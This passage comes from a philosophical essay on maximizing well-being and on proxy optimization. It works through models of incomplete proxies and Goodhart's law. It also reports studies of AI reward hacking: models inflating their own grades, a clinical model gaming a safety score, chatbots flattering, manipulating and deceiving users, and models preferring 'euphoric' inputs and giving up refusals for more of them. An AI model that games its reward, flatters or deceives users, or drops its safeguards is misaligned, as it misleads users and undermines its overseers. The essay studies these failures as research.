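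Hurka accepts that many people would object to destroying one friendship among strangers to produce more friendships, and that the promoting view "may well be false". But he argues that friendship cannot settle the matter. If friendship consists in responding properly to what is good in another person's life, what it involves depends on whether the proper response is only to promote those goods or also to respect them, which is the question in dispute.

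### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, objects to maximizing in a different way. He defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. He thinks that if you happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you treat the old statue as a mere container of beauty. He sometimes adds that a thing can be precious because of its connection with a particular person, and that some things should simply be accepted as given.

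In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader writes the bias as a formula. If an existing thing has value *x* and gets a bonus Δ(*x*) for already existing, we should replace it with something of value *y* only when *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*). If a statue is worth 100 and its bonus is 20, the replacement has to be worth more than 120.

Bader argues that the bonus leads to strange results. Suppose we wrongly replace the statue with one worth 110. The new statue now exists, so it also receives a bonus, and if that bonus is 20 it counts for 130. We should therefore oppose the exchange beforehand but be glad of it afterwards. The same would be true if a machine replaced humanity with blissful minds that were slightly better by the machine's standard. Bader thinks it is more promising to give existing things a status that we have to respect instead of a bonus,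 which would bring Cohen's view closer to Scanlon's.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, doubts Cohen's reason for the bias. We can care about a thing for its own sake and still accept a substitute. If you treasure a dress because Princess Diana owned it, and you lose it in the course of acquiring another of hers, it isn't obvious that you have much to regret. Nor do we have reason to preserve every valuable thing. If you could replace a pleasant sensation with a slightly better one, you should. Cohen's principle wrongly implies that you have some reason to keep the old one, so it would count even against a machine that merely improved our pleasures.

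Nebel compares Cohen's view with two others. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that we have reason to preserve valuable things because we value them. Nebel himself holds that some things, including people, are worth caring about for their own sakes, and that we have reason to preserve them when preserving them is good for them. The three views have different implications for a machine that makes everyone as well off as possible.

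| View | Why we should keep a thing | Wiring up existing people | Breaking people up for material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's | It exists and is valuable | Wrong, if it destroys valuable things such as friendships | Wrong |
| Scheffler's | It is valuable and we value it | Wrong for those who value what would be lost | Wrong for those who value the people |
| Nebel's | Keeping it is good for it, and it is worth caring about for its own sake | Depends on whether it is bad for the people, or for their friendships | Wrong, since it is bad for the people |

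Scheffler's view seems the least suited to restraining a machine, because a machine attached to nothing would have no such reason to preserve anything. Nebel's view works well when the machine would kill people, but a hedonist thinks the electrodes are good for those who receive them. Nebel can still object to the electrodes if friendships have a good of their own, so that ending a friendship is bad for the friendship. He is inclined to believe this, but many people will find it strange.

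Scale is also a problem for all three views. Cohen himself says the bias holds only within limits. In the earlier example, 10 billion people have a total well-being of 1 trillion and the tiny minds have a total of 10 trillion. If we add 50 per cent to the value of the people because they already exist, they still count for only 1.5 trillion. The bias can explain why we should not exchange humanity for something slightly better. To explain why we should not exchange it for something vastly better according to the theory, we would need a much stronger principle, such as a rule against killing people for the sake of others.

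### Whether history adds value

A maximizer can agree that we should keep old things, on the grounds that they are more valuable than their replacements. Sass develops this reply in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is worth more than an identical pen because of its history, and an old cathedral may be worth more than a new one for the same reason. If so, preserving the cathedral is consistent with maximizing value.

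Sass then answers the reply on the conservative's behalf. Suppose a town can either keep its cathedral or replace it with a theme park that would bring in money and give children something to do. It may seem right to keep the cathedral. But if the town had no cathedral and had to choose between building the theme park and building a cathedral that would one day have the same historical importance, it may seem right to build the theme park. In Sass's example, the reason to preserve the cathedral has a weight of 98, the reason to create it 90, and the reason to create the theme park 95. If a thing's value corresponds to the strength of our reason to create it, the theme park is more valuable, but we should still keep the cathedral.

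Sass explains this by saying that demolishing the cathedral would disrespect a shared heritage, whereas not building one would not. The maximizer can reject the intuition or say that a heritage has value beyond that of the things that sustain it. Neither reply is clearly wrong, and we can conclude from the numbers only that the conservative's position is consistent. But if heritage adds value, a machine told to maximize only well-being would ignore that value. A maximizer who gives the second reply has therefore given up welfarism, unless heritage matters only because it makes people better off.

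### A blissful world made from scratch

Suppose the machine leaves humanity alone and travels to an empty galaxy, which it fills with beings who feel constant pleasure from their first moment. It destroys nothing of value and overrides nobody's wishes, so neither Cohen's bias nor respect for free choice gives us a reason to object.

These views can at most explain why the machine had no duty to do what it did. Nebel argues that if existing cannot be better for someone than never existing, caring about people for their own sakes gives us no reason to create more of them. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) also thinks it more sensible to try to make people happy than to make happy people, although he is a consequentialist. But the fact that we have no reason to create a world doesn't show that the world is bad.

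Someone might object that it is disrespectful to design a being that can only feel pleasure. But that being could not have had a richer life, because any richer life would have belonged to someone else. Parfit raised the same problem with the case of a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child now instead of waiting. Sauchelli, in *Introduction to the Collection*, explains that many people think she should have waited, although the child's life is worth living and waiting would have produced a different child. So we may be right to criticize the creation of a life even if it wrongs nobody, but we then need to explain why creating someone with a better life would have been preferable.

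We can find out what people object to by adding a second empty galaxy, where the machine could create beings who are slightly less happy but have friends and learn about their world. Most people would surely prefer this galaxy. Respect for what exists cannot explain the preference, because neither galaxy's inhabitants exist yet. Scanlon could explain it, since he agrees that friendship is partly something to promote. But that would mean a world with friendship and less pleasure is better, which contradicts hedonism combined with welfarism. Anyone who finds the blissful galaxy horrifying therefore has a reason to reject one of those two views, and giving up maximizing will not help.

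### A correct standard can be a bad instruction

The other complaint about maximizing is that it is a bad way to make decisions. In 1876 the philosopher F. H. Bradley objected that utilitarianism would have people making endless calculations about ordinary life. The utilitarian John Austin had already answered this earlier in the century, writing that no sound utilitarian ever thought a lover should kiss "with an eye to a common weal". Henry Sidgwick, another utilitarian, later said that the goal we use to judge whether actions are right need not be the goal we consciously aim at.

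In a 1971 article, the philosopher R. Eugene Bales turned this answer into a distinction between a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing what to do. According to act-utilitarianism, an action is right if it has the best consequences, but it does not follow that people should work out the consequences before they act. Similarly, an investor can judge a portfolio by its value after thirty years and still get the best result by not checking the price in the meantime.

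Peter Railton's essay *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes a person who lives by this distinction. Juan and Linda are married but work in different cities. One week Linda seems low, and Juan makes an extra trip to be with her, although the fare could have paid for a well in a village that needed one. Even allowing for Linda's unhappiness, the well might have done more good. Juan does not compare the two, because he loves Linda. Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist if he would try to change his way of life on learning that another life open to him would do more good. Juan may do the wrong thing this week and still have the character that does the most good over a lifetime, since a man who would have stayed at home might also be colder towards everyone else.

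Pettit adds that some of the good people do depends on why they act. I give you friendship if I visit you out of a friend's concern, but not if I make the same visit because I calculated that it was best. Pettit counts the friendship among the consequences of the visit. A consequentialist who accepts this has a reason to be a real friend, but cannot be thinking about that reason while visiting.

The paradox of hedonism is the same problem applied to one's own pleasure. A hedonist can accept that we enjoy a game more when we are not trying to enjoy ourselves, and conclude that we should pay attention to the game. It would be odd to conclude that pleasure is not what makes the game good for us, since the reason to stop thinking about pleasure was that we would get more of it.

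### Theories that defeat themselves

Parfit discussed these problems in detail in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His main example is the self-interest theory, which says that each person has most reason to make their own life go as well as possible. A theory is directly self-defeating for an individual if successfully following it causes them to do worse at achieving the aims it gives them. It is indirectly self-defeating if being disposed to follow it has this effect. The self-interest theory is indirectly self-defeating because some people's lives would go worse if they were never willing to do what they thought would be worse for them.

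Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who cares above all about making her books as good as possible. She works so hard that she is sometimes exhausted and depressed, and would be happier if she worked a little less. But if she cared less about her books, she would find her work boring and be even less happy. If hedonism is true, Kate does what is worse for her each time she overworks, but her strong desire to write good books, which leads her to overwork, still makes her life go better overall.

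This does not show that the self-interest theory is false. According to the theory, Kate should aim at a good life and, if it would help, become someone who does not always pursue one. A theory can even be self-effacing, which means that, according to it, people should believe some other theory. Parfit imagined that Satan rules the universe, knows which theory of rationality is best, and makes belief in it have bad effects. Satan could do this to any theory, so the bad effects of believing a theory can't show that it is false.

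Direct failures, which affect views that give different people different aims, are more serious. Suppose two parents can each give 1 unit of benefit to their own child or 2 units to the other's child. If both put their own child first, each child gets 1 unit, and if neither does, each gets 2. A morality that tells parents to put their own children first therefore makes both parents less successful by its own standard. Hurka's account of friendship has the same feature, since each person gives extra weight to their own friends. Consequentialism avoids this problem because it gives everyone the same aim.

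None of this explains the disasters. A self-defeating method produces less of what the theory values. But in the electrode case, as usually told, the machine succeeds, and according to hedonism it has produced the best outcome. Anyone who thinks this outcome is bad cannot blame it on a poor decision procedure. The claim about method helps the hedonist only if the machine would have produced more pleasure by some other route, in which case the factual premise is false.

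The distinction may also be less useful for machines than for people. Juan does better by not calculating partly because calculating would take up his attention, spoil his enjoyment and change how he feels about Linda. A machine might have none of these problems. People may still refuse to cooperate with a machine that they know will break any promise for a slight gain, but a sufficiently powerful machine might not need their cooperation.

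### Whether a moral theory has to be usable

Many philosophers think a moral theory is seriously defective if people cannot use it to decide what to do, because morality is supposed to guide us. John Rawls went further and held that the principles of justice must be ones that everyone can publicly accept. Sidgwick had allowed that it might be right for a few enlightened people to follow utilitarianism while teaching the public something simpler. Bernard Williams compared this attitude to that of colonial administrators and called it "Government House utilitarianism".

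A defender can meet part of this objection by making the criterion depend on what an agent could know. Pettit judges an option by the consequences it is rational to expect at the time, so a doctor who prescribes the best-supported drug acts rightly even if the patient has an unforeseeable reaction. This makes the criterion easier to use, but if people would do more good by believing in strict rules, a consequentialist still has a reason to keep quiet about consequentialism.

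If the objection succeeds, and no correct theory of right action can be secret or unusable, that would count against the claim that we should always do what has the best consequences, but not against any theory of well-being. Hedonism is a claim about what is good for a person, not about what anyone should do. A hedonist can openly say that pleasure is the only thing that is good for people and that we should respect their choices anyway.

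Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that the distinction between criterion and procedure breaks down for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to take the actions that earn them the most reward. Utilitarians who tell people to follow rules face a dilemma when breaking a rule would do more good. If they break it, they are back to judging each action by its consequences, and if they keep it, they seem to worship the rule. Roff thinks that a reinforcement learner is in the same position, because the reward signal is both its guide and its measure of success, and that it is in effect a hedonistic act-utilitarian.

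The argument works better against rule-utilitarianism than against Bales's distinction. Juan can admit that his extra trip was wrong by the utilitarian standard without concluding that he should start calculating. Similarly, designers can use a reward to shape a system's habits without the system consulting that reward when it acts. But Roff is right to worry about instructing a system to get as much reward as it can. The designers may have meant the reward only as a standard, but they have told the system to use it as a goal.

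### Uncertainty about what to maximize

The effective altruism movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Holden Karnofsky, a funder of the movement, warns against taking that aim too far. Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, argues that maximizing X means setting everything else aside for X, which is "a terrible idea unless you're really sure you have the right X". He thinks nobody is sure what the good is. Some effective altruists believe that the more people there are in the distant future the better, while others believe something close to the opposite, so the two groups would be enemies if both maximized without restraint.

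Karnofsky expects that people who tried to derive all their actions from a single goal would often be bad friends and partners. He also worries that even if 80 per cent of utilitarians in the movement thought utilitarianism required honesty, the other 20 per cent could make the whole community less trustworthy and reduce the benefits of honesty for everyone else. He believes effective altruists have mostly avoided these problems because they are reasonable people with ordinary, mixed values, not because of their ideas.

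One reply is that correct maximizing would avoid all this, since dishonesty and broken friendships usually do more harm than good. Karnofsky mostly agrees that they do, but he points out that a goal can suffer when many people adopt it. This applies Parfit's point about indirectly self-defeating theories to a social movement. A commenter on the essay disagreed about the danger, arguing that effective altruists face more pressure to be moderate than to be extreme, because they want to be liked and grew up with ordinary morality, and so may forget why maximizing matters.

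Karnofsky's argument is easy to confuse with Scanlon's. Scanlon thinks promotion is the wrong main response to friendship even for someone certain that friendship is good. Karnofsky's argument mostly depends on our being unsure, and would be much weaker if we knew exactly what was good and could measure it. He also says he values honesty for its own sake, but that is a reason to count honesty among the things that matter.

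For this reason, Karnofsky's argument is more a consideration for a careful maximizer to take into account than a reason to stop maximizing. Suppose we think hedonism is 90 per cent likely to be true and an objective list theory is 10 per cent likely to be true. Wiring everyone up to electrodes would be worth 100 if hedonism is true and −1,000 if the list theory is, while modest improvements to people's lives would be worth 20 either way. The expected value of the electrodes is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the maximizer chooses the modest improvements. But if the electrodes would be worth 1,000 if hedonism is true, their expected value is 800, and the maximizer chooses them despite the doubt. These calculations assume that we can compare amounts of value across theories, which many philosophers deny.

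Uncertainty therefore protects people from a maximizer only if the possible losses are large enough compared with the possible gains. One could instead tell the machine to stop once things are good enough, a policy known as satisficing. Pettit, however, thinks it irrational to settle for less when getting more is just as easy. Karnofsky recommends moderation and a mixture of values. He mentions that AI researchers have a similar worry about powerful systems that maximize "not-exactly-the-right-thing". Some of these researchers have proved theorems about when a slightly wrong target leads to very bad results. In such cases, the machine may never have been maximizing well-being.

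## The view that the target was misspecified

A hedonist can easily answer the example of the universe full of smiling faces. That universe contains no pleasure, so hedonism also counts it as worthless. The designers set the machine to produce something other than what they wanted. The view that the target was misspecified explains other disasters in the same way, as cases where the machine increased a proxy for well-being.

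People rely on proxies because the things they care about are often hard to measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* mentions test scores as a proxy for education and GDP as a proxy for welfare. According to Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from economics, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In one mathematical model, an agent that optimizes an incomplete proxy far enough makes things worse under fairly ordinary conditions. Much of the support for the view that the target was misspecified comes from this result, because if proxies failed only occasionally, the view would be a guess about what went wrong in each story.

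### A model of an incomplete proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell 2021) begins with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food turned to gold too. His wish left out something he cared about. The paper's model of such wishes has four parts.

- The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters, such as how much happiness or beauty there is. Each feature has a floor below which it cannot fall.
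- True utility, *u*, measures how good a state is, and goes up when any feature does.
- The proxy, *û*, goes up with some of the features and ignores the others, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call "unmentioned".
- A cost function, *c*, goes up with every feature, and a state *s* is possible only if *c*(*s*) ≤ 0. This represents limited resources.

An agent moves from the current state through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one of these features, say beauty, were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

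Neth works through an example with two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature takes twice the resources of the one before. True utility is *x* + *y*. The best state divides resources equally, with 2^*x* = 2^*y* = 10, which gives *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of about 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so someone tells an agent to raise *x* alone. The agent ends with no beauty, where 2^*x* = 19 and *x* ≈ 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25.

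Whether this is worse than doing nothing depends on the starting point. An agent that starts at (3, 3) might take the following route.

| Happiness (*x*) | Beauty (*y*) | True utility (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the agent uses spare resources, so happiness rises, beauty stays the same, and the world gets close to the best possible state. After that, the agent can add happiness only by giving up beauty. Each unit of beauty it gives up adds less happiness than the one before, from 0.42 for the first to 0.08 for the last. True utility ends up well below where it started. If the agent had started at (2, 2), where true utility is 4, it would have ended in the same place, a slight improvement.

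Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of all four. The squares of their values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. If no feature can fall below 0, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20, but the system ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality and 0 of the other two, for a total of 14.14. In their simulation, true utility rose at first and then fell, whichever two features the proxy contained.

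### When a proxy makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state in general when this happens, using a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that reach that level within the cost limit is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that someone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or fall below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this condition an agent raising any incomplete proxy will push true utility as low as you like, provided that some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. In the example, *x* can never exceed about 4.32 however much beauty the agent sacrifices, so true utility would end near −95.7 if beauty could fall to −100.

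Neth finds two faults in this condition. One is that it guarantees harm only if the floors are low, and they might not be. Compactness holds in the two-feature example, yet the agent that started at (2, 2) improved the world, because beauty could not fall below 0. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) had already summarized the theorem similarly, as showing that an agent can do arbitrarily badly if some possible outcomes are arbitrarily bad.

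The other fault is that Compactness excludes any utility function that limits how bad things can get. Suppose we apply an S-shaped function to *x* + *y*, so that true utility always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same and the agent still ends in the same poor corner, but Compactness no longer holds.

Neth replaces it with two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. An agent that maximizes the proxy drives all unmentioned features to their floors, so it can never reach a best state if Minimal Balance holds. The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, because the best state contains 3.32 of beauty.

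Actual Balance is a stronger condition, about the world as it is. It requires that some unmentioned feature is now above its floor, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. If it holds, the agent eventually leaves the world worse than it found it. It holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

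These conditions also assume less about value than Compactness does. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance needs only a fact about which states are best, so someone who doubts that goodness comes in precise amounts can accept both.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. The ideal proxy loss is the gap in value between the best state and the one the agent reaches, which is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 in the example. Finding out what really matters and aiming at it would be worthwhile if the agent lost less than that by doing so. The actual proxy loss is the value of the agent's starting point minus the value of its final state. It is 1.75 for the agent that starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, for the one that starts at (2, 2).

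Some proxies do no harm. If the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*, the agent ends at (0, 5), which is also the best state. Minimal Balance fails here because *x*, the feature the proxy omits, adds less utility than the same amount of *y*. Whether a proxy is dangerous therefore depends on a judgement about what matters and how much. Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already fairly well-rounded, and that we shouldn't change it radically when we cannot measure everything we value. That seems reasonable for most of what people care about, though someone who thinks the present world is full of misery might give its balance little weight.

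The theorems are also about the long run. They don't show how soon things get worse, and they assume that the agent keeps going until it can't raise the proxy any further. A weak agent might stop in the second row of the table, close to the best state. Disaster cases always involve a powerful agent, so the theorems fit them better than they fit most real uses of proxies.

A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach its real goal for a large reward, *M*, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. On the way to the goal it passes through a state that is useful only as a means. The paper shows that if the proxy gives this state even a reward of *M*/20, the agent will stay there forever. If *M* is 100 and each return trip takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal yields about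 0.1 a step, whereas staying at the means yields 5. A designer who rewarded a machine slightly for earning money, as well as for making people happy, might get a machine that only earned money.

### The same path as a hedonist sees it

For a hedonist who is also a welfarist, only *x* in the table matters, and it rises at every step, from 3 to 4.25. The final state has as much happiness as the world's resources allow, so on this view it is the best possible state and the agent has done its job perfectly. The hedonist accepts the same mathematics but uses a different function as true utility.

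The model does not determine which function is the true utility function. Neth explicitly allows true utility to stand for moral, aesthetic or prudential value, and to be as complicated as we like. So a critic who says that the agent in the example failed because it optimized a proxy has already assumed that beauty matters apart from happiness, which may be true but does not follow from the theorem.

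Using "misspecification" for both problems hides the difference between an *implementation gap*, where the target differs from what is good according to the theory, and a *theory gap*, where what is good according to the theory differs from what is actually good.

The smiling-faces case is an implementation gap, and the model can represent it. Let *x* now be pleasure and *y* smiles, with the same limit on resources. The hedonist's true utility is *x*, but the designers have told the machine to raise *y*. The proof that unmentioned features fall to their minimum values requires only that the proxy goes up with each feature it tracks, so it applies here. The machine ends at (0, 4.25), with as many smiles as possible and no pleasure, although the hedonist's best state is (4.25, 0). Someone might have chosen smiles as a proxy because they go together with pleasure in human beings. But a machine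 that can make smiles without pleasure saves resources by doing so, which breaks the correlation.

A theory gap occurs when the machine is told to raise pleasure and does so. If the result is a disaster, better sensors and more careful programming would not have prevented it, and would have brought it about sooner. A critic must then argue separately against hedonism or welfarism.

Writers on AI often use a definition that covers both gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) counts an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function "different from the true welfare of relevant humans". On this definition, a machine that perfectly maximized human pleasure would be aligned if hedonism were true and misaligned if it were false. So we can't tell from the fact that a machine was misaligned in this sense whether to blame the designers or the theory, though the definition may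 suit engineers, who want to avoid bad outcomes whatever the cause.

Defenders of a theory can make the opposite mistake of blaming every disaster on a misspecified target. A hedonist who dismisses the electrode world because "that is not real pleasure" needs some reason besides the horror of the case. Berridge's evidence that stimulation can produce craving without enjoyment is such a reason, but it applies only to electrodes that have this effect. The universe of tiny pleased minds contains enormous amounts of pleasure by stipulation, so a hedonist can't say that the target was misspecified in that case.

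Whether manufactured desires involve an implementation gap depends on the version of desire theory. On a summative theory, there is none, because a machine that instils strong, easily satisfied desires raises exactly the quantity that the theory equates with well-being. On Heathwood's version, there is a gap if the machine instils mere dispositions without genuine attraction.

### Neth's dilemma and the ways out of it

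Neth thinks that proxies create a dilemma for anyone who wants to make decisions by maximizing something. A broad utility function, sensitive to everything we care about, might be correct, but nobody can write it down. A narrow one, such as one that counts only money, is easy to write down, but it is a proxy, and an agent that maximizes it will eventually do harm. Neth concludes that decision procedures that maximize a function are often self-defeating in the long run, and applies this to effective altruism and cost-benefit analysis. As with Parfit's self-defeating theories, this counts against a way of making decisions, not against the theory of value behind it.

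One might try to avoid the problem by not writing down a utility function. Decision theorists have proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring *a* to *c* whenever it prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, the agent behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function. So perhaps an agent need only obey the axioms. Neth replies that obeying them makes an agent coherent but doesn't limit what it wants, so an AI system could obey every axiom and still kill everyone.

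Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest making the agent leave unmentioned features alone. In the example, an agent that starts at (3, 3) and may not touch beauty stops at (3.58, 3), with a true utility of 6.58. From (2, 2) it stops at (4, 2), with a true utility of 6. Both results are much better than 4.25 and improve on the starting point. However, the designers would have to keep the agent from affecting many things they have not listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is hard.

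Their other suggestion is to keep changing the proxy. Suppose a person checks on the agent at regular intervals and can either give it a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, since the agent might gain a tiny amount of a mentioned feature by destroying a huge amount of an unmentioned one before the first check. The safest policy with such an agent is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which gives up unmentioned features only to free resources for mentioned ones.

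They then define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility gained by putting slightly more resources into it. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, resources put into beauty add four times as much true utility as the same resources put into happiness, so the person should tell the agent to raise beauty next. If the proxy always contains the currently most sensitive features, and the person updates it often enough, an efficient agent improves the world at every step until the highest sensitivities are equal. If the agent also trades only between the most and the least sensitive features, holding everything else constant, it reaches the best possible state.

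Neth objects that this remedy requires us to measure every feature and how much each one contributes to true utility. If we could do that, we would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies, as some machine learning researchers do, helps only if together they cover everything that matters.

Neth prefers a more modest remedy, which the paper calls "chill optimization". We choose the best available proxy, let the agent increase it, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, but it requires us to know only whether true utility is going up or down. Even that can be hard to tell, because the harm may come late or have some other cause. If the agent is an AI system, it must also let us switch it off.

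All of these remedies address the implementation gap, and using them requires a theory of what is good. Suppose a hedonist and someone who values both happiness and beauty each supervise the agent in the table, with instructions to stop it when things get worse. The person who values both stops it at (3.58, 3), because the next trade lowers the total. The hedonist lets it run until no beauty is left, because happiness is still rising. Stopping in time would protect us from bad proxies for our own theory, but if the theory is wrong, we won't know when to stop.

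### Systems that learned to raise their grades

Experiments with trained systems can show implementation gaps fairly directly, because researchers can measure both the target and something closer to what they wanted. They cannot show theory gaps in the same way, because their targets are grades, ratings and choices, not pleasure or fulfilled desire. We do not yet have a case where a system increased well-being, as some theory defines it, and we could judge the result.

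In their experiment on self-grading, Africa and Ting compared three arrangements. In one, an outside measure set the reward and the model did not grade itself. In another, the model graded itself, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence.

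Africa and Ting measured grade inflation, the average grade models gave their own work minus their average accuracy. When the grade set the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries but about 0.20 on film reviews. Models whose grades did not count still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, so the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation on summaries and overconfidence for the rest. On the other two tasks, where answers are either right or wrong, models whose grades did not count showed almost no inflation.

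Mistral still got 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its own grades. This is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which unmentioned features fall because they use up resources that the agent could use for the proxy. A model that gives itself full marks gains nothing by also getting the sums wrong. The summaries are harder to assess because Africa and Ting scored their accuracy with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how closely a text matches a reference summary. ROUGE is also a proxy for quality, so a good summary in different words could score badly.

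The gap here is between getting a good grade and doing good work. Neither the target nor what the researchers wanted included anyone's well-being, so the results don't bear on any theory of well-being.

Researchers have found the same pattern when models don't grade themselves. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers so that it comes to favour the better one. Developers often choose which version to release by its preference margin, which measures how strongly it favours the better answers. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) compares this margin with ability in three models of similar size. For one of them, LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the margin and performance on logic was −0.91, so versions with larger margins tended to reason worse. The other two models behaved differently, so this is evidence that the margin can mislead, not that it always does. *Capability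 Traps in DPO* adds that a short period of aggressive training did lasting damage to arithmetic and formatting, even when the developers eased off afterwards.

A medical example is a little closer to people's welfare. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that gives clinical advice can raise its safety score without giving safer advice. The model can name a class of drugs instead of a particular drug, add a caution that satisfies the rule while leaving the recommendation unchanged, or tell patients more often to consult someone else. The paper does not estimate how often this happens. If it does happen, it is bad on every theory of well-being for the same reason, that patients get ill, so the example does not help us choose between the theories.

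### Flattery and manipulation

Most chatbots learn partly from people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two responses, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works when people can judge an answer immediately, as with computer code, but works badly for advice about relationships and hard decisions. People often like being told they are right, so a system that learns from what they like at the end of a conversation learns to flatter them.

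There is evidence that this happens in products people use. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in 2025 after users found it too flattering. Anderson and colleagues cite research by Cheng and others (2025) in which models endorsed users' questionable accounts of their situations far more often than people did. Cheng and others (2026) found that flattering models made users more dependent on them and less inclined to act for others' benefit. Anderson and colleagues also cite a study in which people readily took a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off for it.

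Flattery leaves an implementation gap on each of the main theories of well-being. A hedonist cares about pleasure over a whole life, but a rating records only how someone felt at the end of a conversation. An objective list theorist might add that flattery deprives people of knowledge about themselves. A desire theorist doesn't have to approve of flattery either, even though users seem to be getting what they want. Someone who asks whether their business plan is any good usually wants the plan to be good, and being told that it is doesn't satisfy that desire.

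Because all three theories condemn flattery, the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Anderson and colleagues likewise criticize ratings without committing themselves to a theory of well-being. The theories would disagree about a chatbot whose flattery made people happier for the rest of their lives, with no bad effects on anyone. That would be a chatbot version of the experience machine, and the studies of real chatbots don't test it.

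Neth also cites a 2025 study, which Carroll worked on too, of language models that went beyond flattery and learned from user feedback to manipulate and deceive particular users. If a model manipulates users into giving it high ratings while their real opinion of it stays the same, the fault lies in the target. If the model changes what users want, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, it is harder to say where the fault lies, because a desire theorist has to decide which of Bob's desires count before anyone can say whether the target matched the theory. Manipulation is the only kind of trained behaviour that raises a question within a theory of well-being, and it does so only because it makes the old problem of manufactured desires a practical one.

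### Inputs that AI models prefer

The experiment most like the electrode case was done on AI models. Richard Ren and others at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, set out to measure what they call functional well-being, meaning that a system behaves as though some experiences were good or bad for it. They take no position on whether AI models are conscious.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams 2026) describes how the measurements work. The researchers gave each of 56 models two conversation transcripts, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" From many such choices, they estimated how much the model preferred each experience and how variable that preference was. They also asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47, and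 the measures agreed more in larger models.

The researchers then searched for inputs that models would prefer as strongly as possible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, the training signal came only from forced choices between two options. The resulting "euphorics" included text describing sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand, as well as images that look like noise to humans but that models described as containing kittens and smiling people. These inputs raised the models' happiness ratings and made their writing more cheerful, though the researchers had not trained the inputs to do either.

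The models' preferences could be extreme. In contrived tests, they chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #72* reports that they also preferred descriptions of cosy afternoons to curing cancer. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that when models were repeatedly offered the same options, they came to choose the euphoric one most of the time. They also became more willing to carry out requests they would normally refuse if someone promised them more of it.

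These results resemble Olds and Milner's with rats, and they raise the same question about what the researchers measured. If the researchers were interested in pleasure, the models' choices were a proxy for it, and searching for the most preferred input could have widened the gap between choice and pleasure. Williams argues that the evidence does not yet distinguish pleasure from preferences without pleasant states, or from judgements about what is valuable. The models may also represent how a character would feel, as an actor can follow a character's pain without being hurt. Ratings and cheerful writing are weak evidence of pleasure, because a model playing a happy character would produce both.

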